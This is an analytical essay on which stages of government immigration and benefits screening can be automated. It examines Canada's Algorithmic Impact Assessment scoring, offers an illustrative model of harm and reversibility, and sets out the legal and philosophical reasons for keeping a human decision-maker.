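# Which Stages of Government Decision-Making Can Be Automated When Human Rights Are at Stake

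## What are the stages of a government screening decision?

A screening process is the series of stages through which a public body decides whether a person gets, keeps or loses a status, a benefit or their liberty. Visa offices, asylum authorities, welfare agencies and tax offices all run such processes. The stages are intake, triage, selection for investigation, evidence, determination, execution and review. Software can be used at any stage, but the harm it can do depends a great deal on which one, so governments have to work out which stages they may automate.

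In April 2018, three Canadian federal departments published a request for information, a preliminary notice in which a government asks companies what they could build before it buys anything. Citizen Lab (2018), a research group at the University of Toronto, reviewed the notice and found that the immigration and justice departments wanted machine learning (software that finds patterns in past cases) to help with legal research, predict the outcome of litigation and spot trends in it. They also wanted to explore whether front-line immigration officers could use the tool to help assess the merits of an application before deciding it.

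They named two kinds of case. A humanitarian and compassionate application is a request to stay in Canada from someone who does not meet the ordinary requirements. The official weighs the applicant's ties to the country and the best interests of any children, and a wrong refusal can split a family. In a pre-removal risk assessment, made shortly before deportation, an official decides what danger the person would face at home. A wrong answer can send someone back to prison or torture. Citizen Lab noted that both are applications of last resort.

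Diana Robinson and Karina Vold, then at Cambridge, discussed immigration screening in *Responsibly deploying AI in the immigration process* (2018), an article for the Canadian magazine Policy Options. They argued that an algorithmic mistake that delays a bank loan is frustrating, but a mistake in an immigration case could be devastating, and the people affected may lack the money or the language skills to fight it in court. They expected automation to make processing faster, cheaper and less biased, but they called on government to "think carefully about which parts of the screening process can be automated".

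They doubted that an algorithm could extract meaning and intent from human statements, for example to judge whether someone holds opinions that would attract persecution. That reason is weaker now, because software handles prose far better than anything on sale in 2018. Their other reason, the harm an error does, still holds. Better software may make errors rarer, but each one does just as much harm to the person deported.

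The departments retreated part of the way. Patrick McEvenue, a policy director at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, the immigration department), and Michelle Mann, a government lawyer, described its thinking in a paper they first wrote in 2019. McEvenue and Mann (2021), in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported no plans to automate decisions in either kind of case. A follow-up notice, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Litigation Support Solution* (2020), described a research and prediction tool for up to 75 government users, and ruled out its use by front-line decision-makers. So the same technique, on the same two kinds of case, moved from the stage where an official decides to the stage where the parties go to court. That is a much safer place for it, though not a neutral one, since the government's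 lawyers could forecast a case and the applicant's might not be able to. (The purchasing department did hope that users outside government would eventually benefit.)

### Rules, trained models and language models

What a machine can do at each stage depends on its type. The simplest type follows "if-then" rules that programmers write in advance, such as "if the passport expires before the return date, then ask for a new one." Canada's electronic travel authorisation, an online clearance for travellers who don't need a visa, works this way, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Anyone who has the rules can trace why a file got its result, but a badly written rule affects every file that meets its condition.

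Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with a statistical model. Developers fit the model to a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and it then estimates the most likely outcome for a new case. The choice of which outcome to predict matters a great deal, because an officer's approval does not prove that the person deserved it. A model trained on officers' past decisions will repeat their habits, including the bad ones. Removing nationality or religion from the data may not help, because a home address can stand in for either. The system can also wrongly flag a person, for example as a fraud (a false positive), or miss a real case (a false negative). Developers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other.

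A language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text a user supplies. It can summarise a file, translate a statement or draft a letter, but it can also produce fluent, false sentences, called hallucinations. In March 2026, Peoples Gazette (2026), a Nigerian news site, relayed a Toronto Star report about Kémy Adé, a postdoctoral researcher whom IRCC refused permanent residence after a review that used generative AI. The refusal listed wiring control circuits and building robot panels among her duties. Hallucination seems the likely cause of the error, although a column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) acknowledged that an officer, a tool or both can mischaracterise a job.

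IRCC's analysts have also combined these techniques by fitting models to past decisions and then using the models to generate if-then rules, which keeps the final logic readable. IRCC considers systems that keep learning on their own generally unsuitable for administrative decisions, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Manila applies online for a visa to spend a month with her sister in Toronto.

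At intake, the applicant fills in the form, pays, and uploads her passport, a photograph, bank statements and a letter from her employer. Software can check that nothing is missing, crop the photograph to the international standard and copy her details from one system to another. A mistake at this stage usually does little harm because she can resend the photograph, but it does more if a deadline passes in the meantime.

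The file then goes through triage, which sorts cases by urgency, complexity or risk to determine who looks at them and when. A model might put her file in the simple pile, or in the complex one because she is bringing a child. Her application is still undecided, but triage may already have shortened or lengthened her wait by weeks, and an officer may well read her file differently if it is labelled "complex".

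Selection for investigation is a separate stage that determines which applicants are checked more closely. An officer investigating an applicant might telephone her employer, ask for more bank statements or call her to an interview. Software can propose whom to investigate by matching applicants' details against other databases or by flagging files that differ from the usual pattern. An applicant who is wrongly flagged bears the burden of the investigation even if it clears her.

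The next stage is to establish the facts on which the decision will rest, such as whether the job exists, whether the money belongs to the applicant, and whether the woman in the photograph is the woman in the passport. Software can compare faces, look for signs of tampering in a bank statement (IRCC is experimenting with this), or condense forty pages into one. An officer who reads only that page depends on what the software included.

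The determination is the decision to grant or refuse an application. For a Canadian visa, an applicant must be both eligible, meaning she meets the conditions for that kind of visa, and admissible, meaning no bar, such as a security concern, keeps her out. Software could recommend or make the decision on either question. According to a government statement on openparliament.ca, Canada lets software approve eligibility for some visitor visas, but an officer decides admissibility and only an officer may refuse an application.

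Execution puts the determination into effect. For her, that means a visa or a refusal letter, plus a database entry that other officials may consult for years. Software can do all of this in seconds. In other screening processes, execution means stopping a payment, recovering a debt, or detaining or deporting someone. Speed is a doubtful advantage in those cases, because the gap between determination and execution is often the only time in which an appeal can still prevent the harm.

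If IRCC refuses her, she can seek review, ultimately from the Federal Court. Software can also help at this stage by selecting files for quality control or forecasting litigation. The court has heard several challenges involving one such program, Chinook, which IRCC officers use to process applications. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that an applicant must show how the tool affected the decision in her own case, not just speculate about it. This is hard to do if she has never seen the officer's screen.

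Real cases do not move through the stages this neatly. An interview produces new evidence, which can prompt an investigation, and software output from one stage can reappear at another.

### How much of the work the machine does

Naming the stage leaves open how large a part the machine plays in it. McEvenue and Mann set out a spectrum with five steps:

1. File triage: software sorts files by complexity, and the officer learns only the level of complexity.
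2. Triage and synopsis: the officer also receives a summary of the file, with or without a score.
3. Triage and recommendation: the officer receives a recommended outcome as well.
4. Automated decision with human review: software produces a decision, and a person reviews it and makes the final one.
5. Automated decision without human review: no person reviews the decision before it becomes final.

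Steps 1 to 4 are partial automation, because a person still makes the determination, and step 5 is full automation. McEvenue and Mann argue that the larger the machine's part, the more care a department must take to respect administrative law, the body of law that governs official decisions. The spectrum is useful, but it places each decision at a single step, and Canada's visitor visas don't fit at one. For a simple application, software alone decides eligibility, which is step 5, and an officer then examines admissibility in the traditional way. The spectrum also leaves out, as its designers acknowledge, how much people took part in designing the system, how the system changes over time and what checks follow the decision.

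IRCC drew its lines differently in 2026. It classes triaging applications and creating summaries as low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". It classes flagging anomalies and recommending options as medium risk, and it is not looking to adopt fully autonomous AI. It says its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. Federal rules separately grade each system by the impact of its decisions. The low rating seems too generous for summaries of an applicant's file, though the strategy's own example is the less serious case of summarizing access-to-information requests. On the five-step spectrum, a synopsis already comes between the officer and the file, and McEvenue and Mann warned officers to guard against bias when a system highlights information for them. If a summary listed someone else's job as Adé's, an officer could refuse the application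 because of that error without any tool recommending refusal.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out an older scheme from engineering. It divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can set a separate level of automation for each, so a system may gather all the information without making any decisions. This handles the visitor visa better than a single line does. But the engineers had operators such as air traffic controllers in mind, not the people subject to the decisions. "Analysing information" covers both a program that distributes files among offices and one that marks an applicant as a probable fraud, although the difference matters greatly to the applicant.

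In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, legal scholar Palmiotto (2024) starts from the applicant's perspective. Using a survey of systems in European migration and asylum offices, she asks whether each system's outcome is a decision about an individual, what part a human plays in that outcome, what humans do with the software's output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. She derives four categories from the answers.

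A solely automated decision is one in which humans play no meaningful part. One researcher found that, for visas, residence and citizenship, authorities fully automate only positive decisions. Automated triage sorts cases and assigns them to staff. Britain used it to send more complex cases to more senior staff in the EU Settlement Scheme, which had received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents by March 2023. Automated suspicion picks people out for scrutiny. A British tool, for example, rates engaged couples green or red for the risk of a sham marriage, and a high-risk rating can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Automated evidence is used to prove a fact. Canada's refugee tribunal stripped two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, of refugee status mainly because of a photo comparison that it took as proof that they were Kenyan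 and not Somali. The Federal Court later found that decision unreasonable and unfair.

The British government calls its marriage tool "triage". Palmiotto objects that the word draws attention away from the investigation that follows, and she is surely right that couples questioned about their sex life would see this as more than an administrative step. Her categories overlap, as she says, because the couple's rating stays available as evidence to the caseworker who later considers an application for permanent residence.

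The three schemes match the seven stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Step on McEvenue and Mann's spectrum | Function in the engineers' model | Palmiotto's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | none | acquiring information | none |
| Triage | 1 | analysing information | automated triage |
| Selection for investigation | none of its own | analysing information | automated suspicion |
| Evidence | 2 | acquiring and analysing information | automated evidence |
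| Determination | 3 to 5 | selecting a decision | solely automated decision, if no person plays a meaningful part |
| Execution | none | implementing the action | none |
| Review | none after the final decision | none | none |

Only the engineers' model includes execution, and none of the three includes review after a final decision. Whether anyone can still undo an error depends largely on those two stages.

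### Discretion, fairness and rights

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to weigh circumstances that no fixed rule settles. Checking a passport's expiry date requires no discretion, but deciding whether a child's schooling and a sick grandmother justify letting a family stay is almost entirely discretionary, which made humanitarian applications a bold choice for a pilot. Officials must not "fetter" their discretion, meaning that they must not mechanically apply a policy, or someone else's answer, where the law calls for their own judgement. McEvenue and Mann cite *Kanthasamy* (2015), in which Canada's Supreme Court held that the immigration department cannot dictate rules to the person deciding. A score on the official's screen could have the same effect even if no one ordered the official to follow it. When McEvenue and Mann wrote, courts had said little about software, and not all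 of it was hostile. In *Dhillon* (2016), the Federal Court accepted an automated system that referred previous offenders for closer border checks, noting that it did not refer them every time they tried to enter.

Procedural fairness is the duty to let people take a meaningful part in decisions about them. They must know the case they have to meet and have a chance to answer it, and the duty is stricter the more the decision matters to them. In a routine visa application, the applicant knows the criteria and supplies the facts herself, so an officer may not need to write to her again. That changes if the officer relies on information she has not seen, such as a match in another database or, probably, a fraud score.

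Several human rights underlie these rules. The right to liberty protects people from arbitrary detention and is at stake when an agency scores migrants or prisoners for risk. Non-refoulement, the ban on sending people to places where they face persecution or torture, appears in the 1951 Refugee Convention. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions to this ban when the danger is torture. The right to social security, in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, covers payments a household may need for rent and food, so wrongly suspending them for a few weeks can do damage that back payments will not repair.

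Software can infringe the right to equality earlier than any other right, since a model can send one nationality's cases to slower processing long before anyone decides them. The right forbids both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral factor disadvantages a protected group more than others. Discrimination is difficult to prove. In *Ewert* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged risk assessment tools that Canada's prison service had never properly validated for Indigenous people. McEvenue and Mann report that the Supreme Court found a breach of the service's statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, rather than of the right to equality.

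The right to an effective remedy means a real chance to have an independent body correct a violation. It depends on earlier stages, because people cannot contest a flag they don't know about. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case on the automated screening of air passengers, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court. But Robinson and Vold had already warned that if everyone knows which phrases the software rewards, traffickers will put those phrases into applications. They suggested that a neutral regulator see the whole system, while each applicant sees only the details of their own case. That may be enough for a visitor whose file was sorted incorrectly. But a person facing deportation because of a score would need to challenge the score itself, and the details of one case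 are unlikely to be enough for that.

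## How can the stakes and reversibility of a decision be measured?

The stakes of a decision are how badly a wrong answer can harm the person it concerns. Its reversibility is how fully and how quickly a wrong answer can be undone in practice, and how much of a burden undoing it places on that person. A deportation clearly has higher stakes than a visitor visa decision and is harder to reverse. Some systems are harder to compare, such as one that sorts work permit applications and one that picks out old benefit claims for recalculation, but departments still have to decide how much care each needs. Canada's government uses a points score to do this.

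### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated decision system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets departments' rules on technology and information. The score determines which safeguards the department must adopt under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Officials fill in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and they publish the final result. The directive also covers tools that only assist an officer, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

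The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce the risk, worth up to 77.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | reasons for automating, groups served |
| System | 9 | 17 | what it can do, who built it |
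| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | whether anyone can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | the field, such as immigration or social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | use of personal information, security classification |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | whom the department consulted, and when |
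| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The points from the risk areas add up to the raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), and nothing otherwise. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169, which determines the system's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

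A raw score of 90 is 53% of 169, which puts a system at Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the deduction reduces the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The same deduction moves any system with a raw score between roughly 51% and 59% down a level.

The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no credit. A department could also earn it without consulting anyone, by scoring nearly all of the 67 points available for the de-risking questions. A bigger worry is that the 15% comes off the total, so mitigation measures offset points that the department scored for irreversible harm. Good data checks may well lower the error rate, and an audit trail helps officials find a mistake, but neither makes it easier to bring back someone who has already been deported.

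The Secretariat also states on its page that carrying out mitigation measures does not change a project's level, which seems to contradict the deduction. The two are consistent if this statement refers to the safeguards that the directive imposes once the level is known. On that reading, only a new assessment can change the level.

### What each level requires

The pre-June 2025 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gave each impact level a typical degree of reversibility and specified who had to take part.

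| Level | Score | Typical impacts of a decision | Who makes the decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | "reversible and brief" | the system may decide without direct human involvement | no special approval |
| II | 26–50% | "likely reversible and short-term" | the system may decide without direct human involvement | no special approval |
| III | 51–75% | difficult to reverse, and ongoing | a person makes the final decision and intervenes at set points before it | the deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
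| IV | 76–100% | "irreversible and perpetual" | a person makes the final decision and intervenes at set points before it | the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The boundary between Levels II and III therefore matters most to the person concerned, and the worked example crosses it. An official had to make the final decision when the system scored 53%, but at 45% the directive allowed the same system to decide the same cases alone. Other law may still require an official to decide, as it does for refusing a Canadian visa. Outside scrutiny starts at Level II. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must publish an expert review, or a plain summary of one, for any system at that level or higher.

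The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. In *Progress on AI in government*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists the amendment's aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Secretariat's draft from seven months earlier, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), details what it intended for the levels.

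The draft kept the same progression, from "easily reversible, and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual", but its longer definitions also covered the system's context and the sensitivity of its data. Systems at Levels I and II could still decide alone, with people checking quality and able to override them. At Levels III and IV, a person would still make the final decision, and people would also have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The amended directive numbers its subsections differently, so the two texts are not identical, and the draft shows what the Secretariat intended but not necessarily the exact rule now in force. The May 2026 page confirms that human involvement still increases with the level and that the level still depends partly on reversibility.

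The word "partly" is new, though. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described the levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". That did not match how the levels were calculated. They came from a percentage of 126 points, and the whole impact area, in which reversibility was a single topic, carried only 42 of them. The current page lists reversibility and duration alongside context and data, which describes the score more accurately but also implies that it does not measure reversibility very directly.

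### The score at its limits

Extreme cases show how a scoring method weights its factors. A system that made the gravest possible decisions, using perfect data and a transparent algorithm, would get the maximum points for impact (52) and type of decision (8) and none for anything else. Its score would be 60 of 169, or 36%. That is Level II, at which the older directive let a system decide by itself.

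Conversely, a system with no points for impact or type of decision, and the maximum everywhere else, scores 109 of 169, which is 64%, or Level III. A harmless decision made with messy, sensitive data by an opaque algorithm therefore ranks above an irreversible one made with clean data. The share of available points assigned to impact and type of decision has fallen slightly, from 39% (49 of 126) to 36% (60 of 169), as the Secretariat has added questions.

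Neither system could exist in practice. A tool used in deportation would handle personal information, serve disadvantaged groups and probably attract lawsuits, all of which add points. With full marks for impact and decision, it would need about 26 more points to reach Level III, or about 41 if the department had earned the deduction, and it would probably get them. But the safeguard for someone facing deportation would then depend on answers about who collected the data and how many sources it came from, which have little to do with how a mistake would affect that person.

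The questions on impact appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Officials classify impacts as "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible", and their duration as brief, some months, years or mostly perpetual. They rate the possible effects on rights and freedoms, on equality and dignity, on health and on economic interests, each from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and name the human rights frameworks they considered. They also rate the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. The remaining questions include how the system affects staff, whether the work involves discretion, and whether the department has tested the system on people with disabilities. Many of these are good questions, but they dilute the ones about severity.

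Officials must also pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For mitigation this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk it is the opposite of cautious, because a department that has never looked into how long a wrongful refusal affects people would score the same as one that found the effects to be brief.

Departments also score themselves. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye's August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, draws on interviews with two of the officials who run the tool. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality. IT departments often completed the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in human rights or law may be poorly equipped to judge impacts in those areas.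 Departments don't have to work with his team. Kaye also reported that the team sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, so the weights are policy choices, even though the resulting score looks like a measurement.

The assessment tool's main strength is that departments publish the results, and immigration is the best example. Departments had published 22 assessments when Kaye wrote, nearly half of them for systems used by IRCC. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told her he was critical of the process, but the assessments are the main public source on the systems that affect his clients. To its assessment of a system that triages work permit applications from young people abroad, IRCC attached an analysis of how the system affected different groups. Lawyers learned from that document that travel history, medical requests and country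 of origin influenced how the system categorised applicants, which is much more useful for challenging it than the percentage score.

Setting a minimum level would be a fairly simple way to fix the scoring problem. Any system that could make an irreversible decision with a very high impact on rights would go to Level IV, however officials answered the other questions. Officials already answer the two questions this rule would need.

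### Legal and practical reversibility

Almost every decision in a screening process can be legally reversed, because a tribunal, court or senior official has the power to set it aside. But reversing the decision may not restore what the person lost.

Whether a wrong decision can be reversed often depends on time. Suppose an officer wrongly refuses the woman from Manila a visa to attend her sister's wedding in Toronto. A judge who overturns the refusal a year later will normally send the application back for a new decision, and even if the new officer grants the visa, she will have missed the wedding. If she had only wanted to see her sister at some point, the same delayed correction would have restored nearly everything. Reversibility therefore depends on the applicant's circumstances as well as the type of decision, and a questionnaire that a department completes once for a whole system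 can't account for those circumstances.

The cost of going to court also affects how often decisions are corrected. Challenging a visitor visa refusal in court means paying a lawyer in another country, and the bill may well exceed the price of the trip, so a sensible person gives up or applies again. Decisions with low stakes may therefore be corrected very rarely, even though the law doesn't make them hard to correct. People facing deportation have every reason to fight, but they may be in detention, short of money, or unable to argue a case in English or French.

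Some losses remain even after a complete legal victory. Palmiotto describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system to help identify supposed fraud. She writes that the accusations drove thousands of families into debt or poverty and led the authorities to take more than a thousand children into care. A government can cancel a debt and pay compensation, but it can't give a child back the years away from home. Each of those decisions could presumably be challenged in some way, and an official asked at the outset whether a benefit decision was reversible could have said yes in good faith.

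The Canadian question partly avoids this problem because officials must report whether the impacts of a decision are reversible, not just the decision itself. But an official can tick "likely reversible" without knowing how long an appeal takes, what it costs or how many people win. The older directive only required departments to offer whatever recourse options already existed. In its 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat added that recourse should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". That is much closer to practical reversibility, and departments could publish figures for it, such as the median time from a wrong decision to its correction and what a typical appellant spends on fees and legal help.

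### A simple model of harm

A short formula shows how these pieces fit together:

harm per case = error rate × [share corrected × harm until correction + share uncorrected × lasting harm]

The error rate is the share of all cases in which the person wrongly gets an adverse decision. If the error is later corrected, the person suffers only until then, but otherwise they suffer the lasting harm. The table compares a visitor visa with a removal. **Every number in it is illustrative**, and one unit of harm is what a wrongly refused visitor suffers while waiting for a correction.

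| | Visitor visa | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors corrected | 40% | 50% |
| Harm until correction | 1 | 100 |
| Lasting harm if uncorrected | 3 | 1,000 |
| **Harm per case** | **0.22** | **11** |

The expected harm per case is 0.10 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3) = 0.22 for the visa and 0.02 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 11 for the removal. The removal process makes errors a fifth as often but does fifty times as much harm per case. Officials would have to cut its error rate to 0.04%, or one case in 2,500, to bring its harm down to that of the visa process. The exact ratio is unreliable because the inputs are invented, but it would take quite implausible inputs to make the visa process the more harmful of the two.

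The model is more useful for comparing ways of running the same process. Halving the error rate for removals, from 2% to 1%, halves the harm from 11 to 5.5. Keeping the error rate at 2% but raising the share of errors corrected from 50% to 90% reduces the harm to 3.8, so on these numbers, better appeals do more good than a much more accurate system. If the authorities carry out removals so quickly that they correct only 10% of errors in time, the harm rises from 11 to 18.2, even though the error rate is still 2%.

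This also shows how a more accurate machine could do more harm than an official. Suppose an official is wrong in 3% of removal cases but gives reasons that a lawyer can challenge, so appeals correct half of the errors. The harm is 16.5. If a machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its errors are so hard to contest that appeals correct only a tenth of them, the harm is 18.2. Whether real systems behave like this is an empirical question, but comparing error rates alone would not reveal the difference in harm.

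Real numbers are very hard to fill in. Lasting harm has no natural unit, and two reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten. The error rate is even harder to estimate, because departments mostly learn about errors from successful appeals. In the removal example, appeals would reveal half of the errors, so the department would record an error rate of 1% instead of 2%. If faster removals then cut the share of errors corrected to a tenth, the recorded rate would fall to 0.2%, even though the harm had risen by about two-thirds. To avoid this, a department would have to re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody appealed.

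An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. An overall rate of 2% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of the people and 11% for the remaining tenth, who might share a nationality. Harm per case would then be 60.5 for that group and 5.5 for everyone else. The Canadian questionnaire does cover this by requiring officials to state whether particular groups would suffer the most significant effects and whether they have compared the system's performance across groups.

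The formula also does not count errors in the applicant's favour or burdens on people who eventually get the right decision, such as an intrusive interview after a false flag. It measures only one kind of harm at the determination stage, so a department would need separate figures for other harms and stages.

### Absolute and qualified rights

Human rights law divides rights into qualified and absolute ones. A state may restrict a qualified right, such as respect for private and family life, if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim and goes no further than the aim requires. Judges in such cases already weigh the harm of a restriction against its benefits, so a harm model can inform their reasoning. For instance, a court could weigh a delay of some weeks to a couple's wedding against the aim of preventing sham marriages.

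An absolute right cannot be weighed against other interests. The prohibition of torture is the standard example, and it includes non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to danger, when the danger is torture. In *Chahal* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not deport a Sikh activist to India, where he faced a real risk of ill-treatment, however dangerous the government believed him to be. Outside the Convention against Torture, non-refoulement is not always absolute. The Refugee Convention has an exception for refugees who endanger the host country's security, and in *Suresh* (2002) Canada's Supreme Court left open the possibility of deportation to torture in exceptional circumstances.

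The harm model conflicts with absolute rights as soon as anyone adds up cases. Suppose a country handles a million visitor visas and ten thousand removals a year. On the illustrative numbers, the visa process causes 220,000 units of harm and the removal process 110,000, so the visa process looks twice as bad. Worse, one uncorrected wrongful removal equals about 333 uncorrected visa refusals in the model. A change that prevented 400 such refusals but sent one more person to torture would therefore count as an improvement, even though an absolute right forbids that exchange. Raising the figure for lasting harm only changes how many refusals would offset one removal. The Canadian score allows similar trade-offs on a smaller scale, because it adds points for irreversible harm to points for data quality.

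The right also belongs to the individual, so a woman who fears torture is entitled to have someone examine the danger she herself would face. Telling her that the process is right 98% of the time does not answer her claim, even if the figure is true.

One response is to ban some uses instead of scoring them. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a list of unacceptable uses. The examples included using software that infers emotions to make a decision without human oversight, and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The Secretariat planned to put the list in a different directive, and its summary of the June 2025 amendments does not mention the list. A ban fits an absolute right better than a score does, but it is hard to draft. The Secretariat also proposed that the government should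 not use AI that "could negatively impact individuals' human rights". Read literally, that would prohibit nearly every immigration tool, including one that only sends some files to a slower queue.

Averaging still has a proper use here. Even under an absolute ban, any process that handles thousands of removals will get some wrong. The legal test is itself partly about probability, since the Convention against Torture applies where there are "substantial grounds" for believing that a person would be in danger. Officials therefore have to estimate that danger, but they may not weigh it against a benefit to someone else. Suppose one way of running risk assessments wrongly sends back 20 people in every thousand, and another wrongly sends back 10. A department that refused to count these errors would have no grounds for choosing the safer method. It should compare the methods by how many people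 each wrongly removes, and leave out any savings in officers' time.

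## What are the reasons for keeping a person in the decision?

If a department found that fewer people were wrongly removed from the country when software decided than when officials did, anyone who still wanted an official to decide would need a reason other than accuracy. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several, and they apply to different stages. For example, a good reason for having a person conduct an asylum interview may not justify having a person check the form.

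### A hearing before someone who can respond

The most familiar reason is that people should be able to put their case to someone who can respond. This assumes that the applicant knows something that isn't in the file, and that the listener can ask about it and change the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The software had flagged her by mistake, and the mistake was found only when one person took the trouble to look into it.

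Both assumptions hold when an official has to decide whether to believe someone. Suppose a man tells an asylum officer that soldiers arrested him in March, but his written statement says May. The officer can ask why, and he may explain that he converted the date from another calendar, or that the soldiers came twice. If he has no documents, his answer may decide the case. Neither assumption applies much when software checks whether a form is complete. If page four is missing, there is nothing to discuss, and he can upload it. If he can't obtain a document at all, he needs some way to explain that. Triage is usually more like checking a form than interviewing an applicant.

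Part of this reason is weaker than it was in 2020, because a language model can now ask about the two dates and take account of the reply. Gathering the applicant's information therefore no longer clearly requires a person. The other part is the belief that a hearing matters even when it doesn't change the outcome, because it shows respect. Huq doubts that officials reliably show that respect. In a mass system such as welfare, an applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who rushes her case or dislikes her, and a machine might do less harm to her dignity. Bad benefits interviews are like this, but better interviews would also solve the problem. Some asylum seekers might even prefer to describe sexual violence to a machine, though probably fewer would want the machine to decide whether to believe them.

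### Discretion and the unusual case

Some laws leave open which facts matter, and some cases are unlike any earlier one. For example, a family might ask to stay in the country because their son is the only matching bone marrow donor for a cousin. A model fitted to past applications probably has no field for this. A language model might well identify this reason in the family's letter, but the law still leaves it to an official to decide how much it should count.

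Huq replies that new facts often can't affect the outcome. If the speed limit is 50, a driver's reasons for doing 60 don't matter, though they would if the rule were to "drive reasonably". Many benefit rules are like the speed limit. He adds that even an open standard tends to develop predictable sub-rules once officials have applied it thousands of times. His argument is plausible for an income ceiling, but much less so for a humanitarian application, which exists for people whom the ordinary rules don't fit.

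Huq also rejects mercy as a basis for the right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But humanitarian applicants are asking for something more definite than mercy. They have a right to have someone weigh their circumstances, though not a right to a favourable answer. Huq accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component for the foreseeable future. He calls this a practical limit on the technology rather than a right, but that distinction would make little difference to the family.

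*A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure), describes a similar limit. Developers have to state a system's goal mathematically, which they can do for "predict eligibility with as few errors as possible". If the system must also be fair to racial minorities, they have to choose a definition of fairness and say exactly how much accuracy to give up for it, and legislatures seldom specify either. Officials settle such conflicts case by case without stating how much of one goal they are trading for the other. That can conceal bad choices, but it also means nobody has to settle the moral question in advance for every future applicant.

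Discretion is a strong reason to keep a person at the determination stage, but it has almost no bearing on intake. It is sometimes also a strong reason to keep a person at the execution stage, where an official may be able to postpone a removal because a child is in hospital.

### Reasons, and someone who answers for them

People can challenge a decision effectively only if they know its grounds, and requiring officials to write reasons makes them work out those reasons first. Huq thinks the demand for reasons is overstated, since police stop people in the street without written reasons and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. He also argues that software has reasons behind it because its designers chose the data and the goal. But a designer's reason for including travel history doesn't tell an applicant why *her* travel history counted against her. Coglianese,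 who is generally optimistic about automation, concedes that officials usually can't give a compelling reason for a particular machine-learning output.

Language models create almost the opposite difficulty, since they can generate as many reasons as anyone wants. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department. A tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence in an unemployment benefits case and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review and sign the recommendation. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed, they would revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

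Five minutes is not long enough to read the transcript of a contested hearing. The claimant would get a reasoned ruling signed by a person who might not have worked through the reasons. The plan also requires an investigation when a referee disagrees, which gives a busy referee some incentive to sign.

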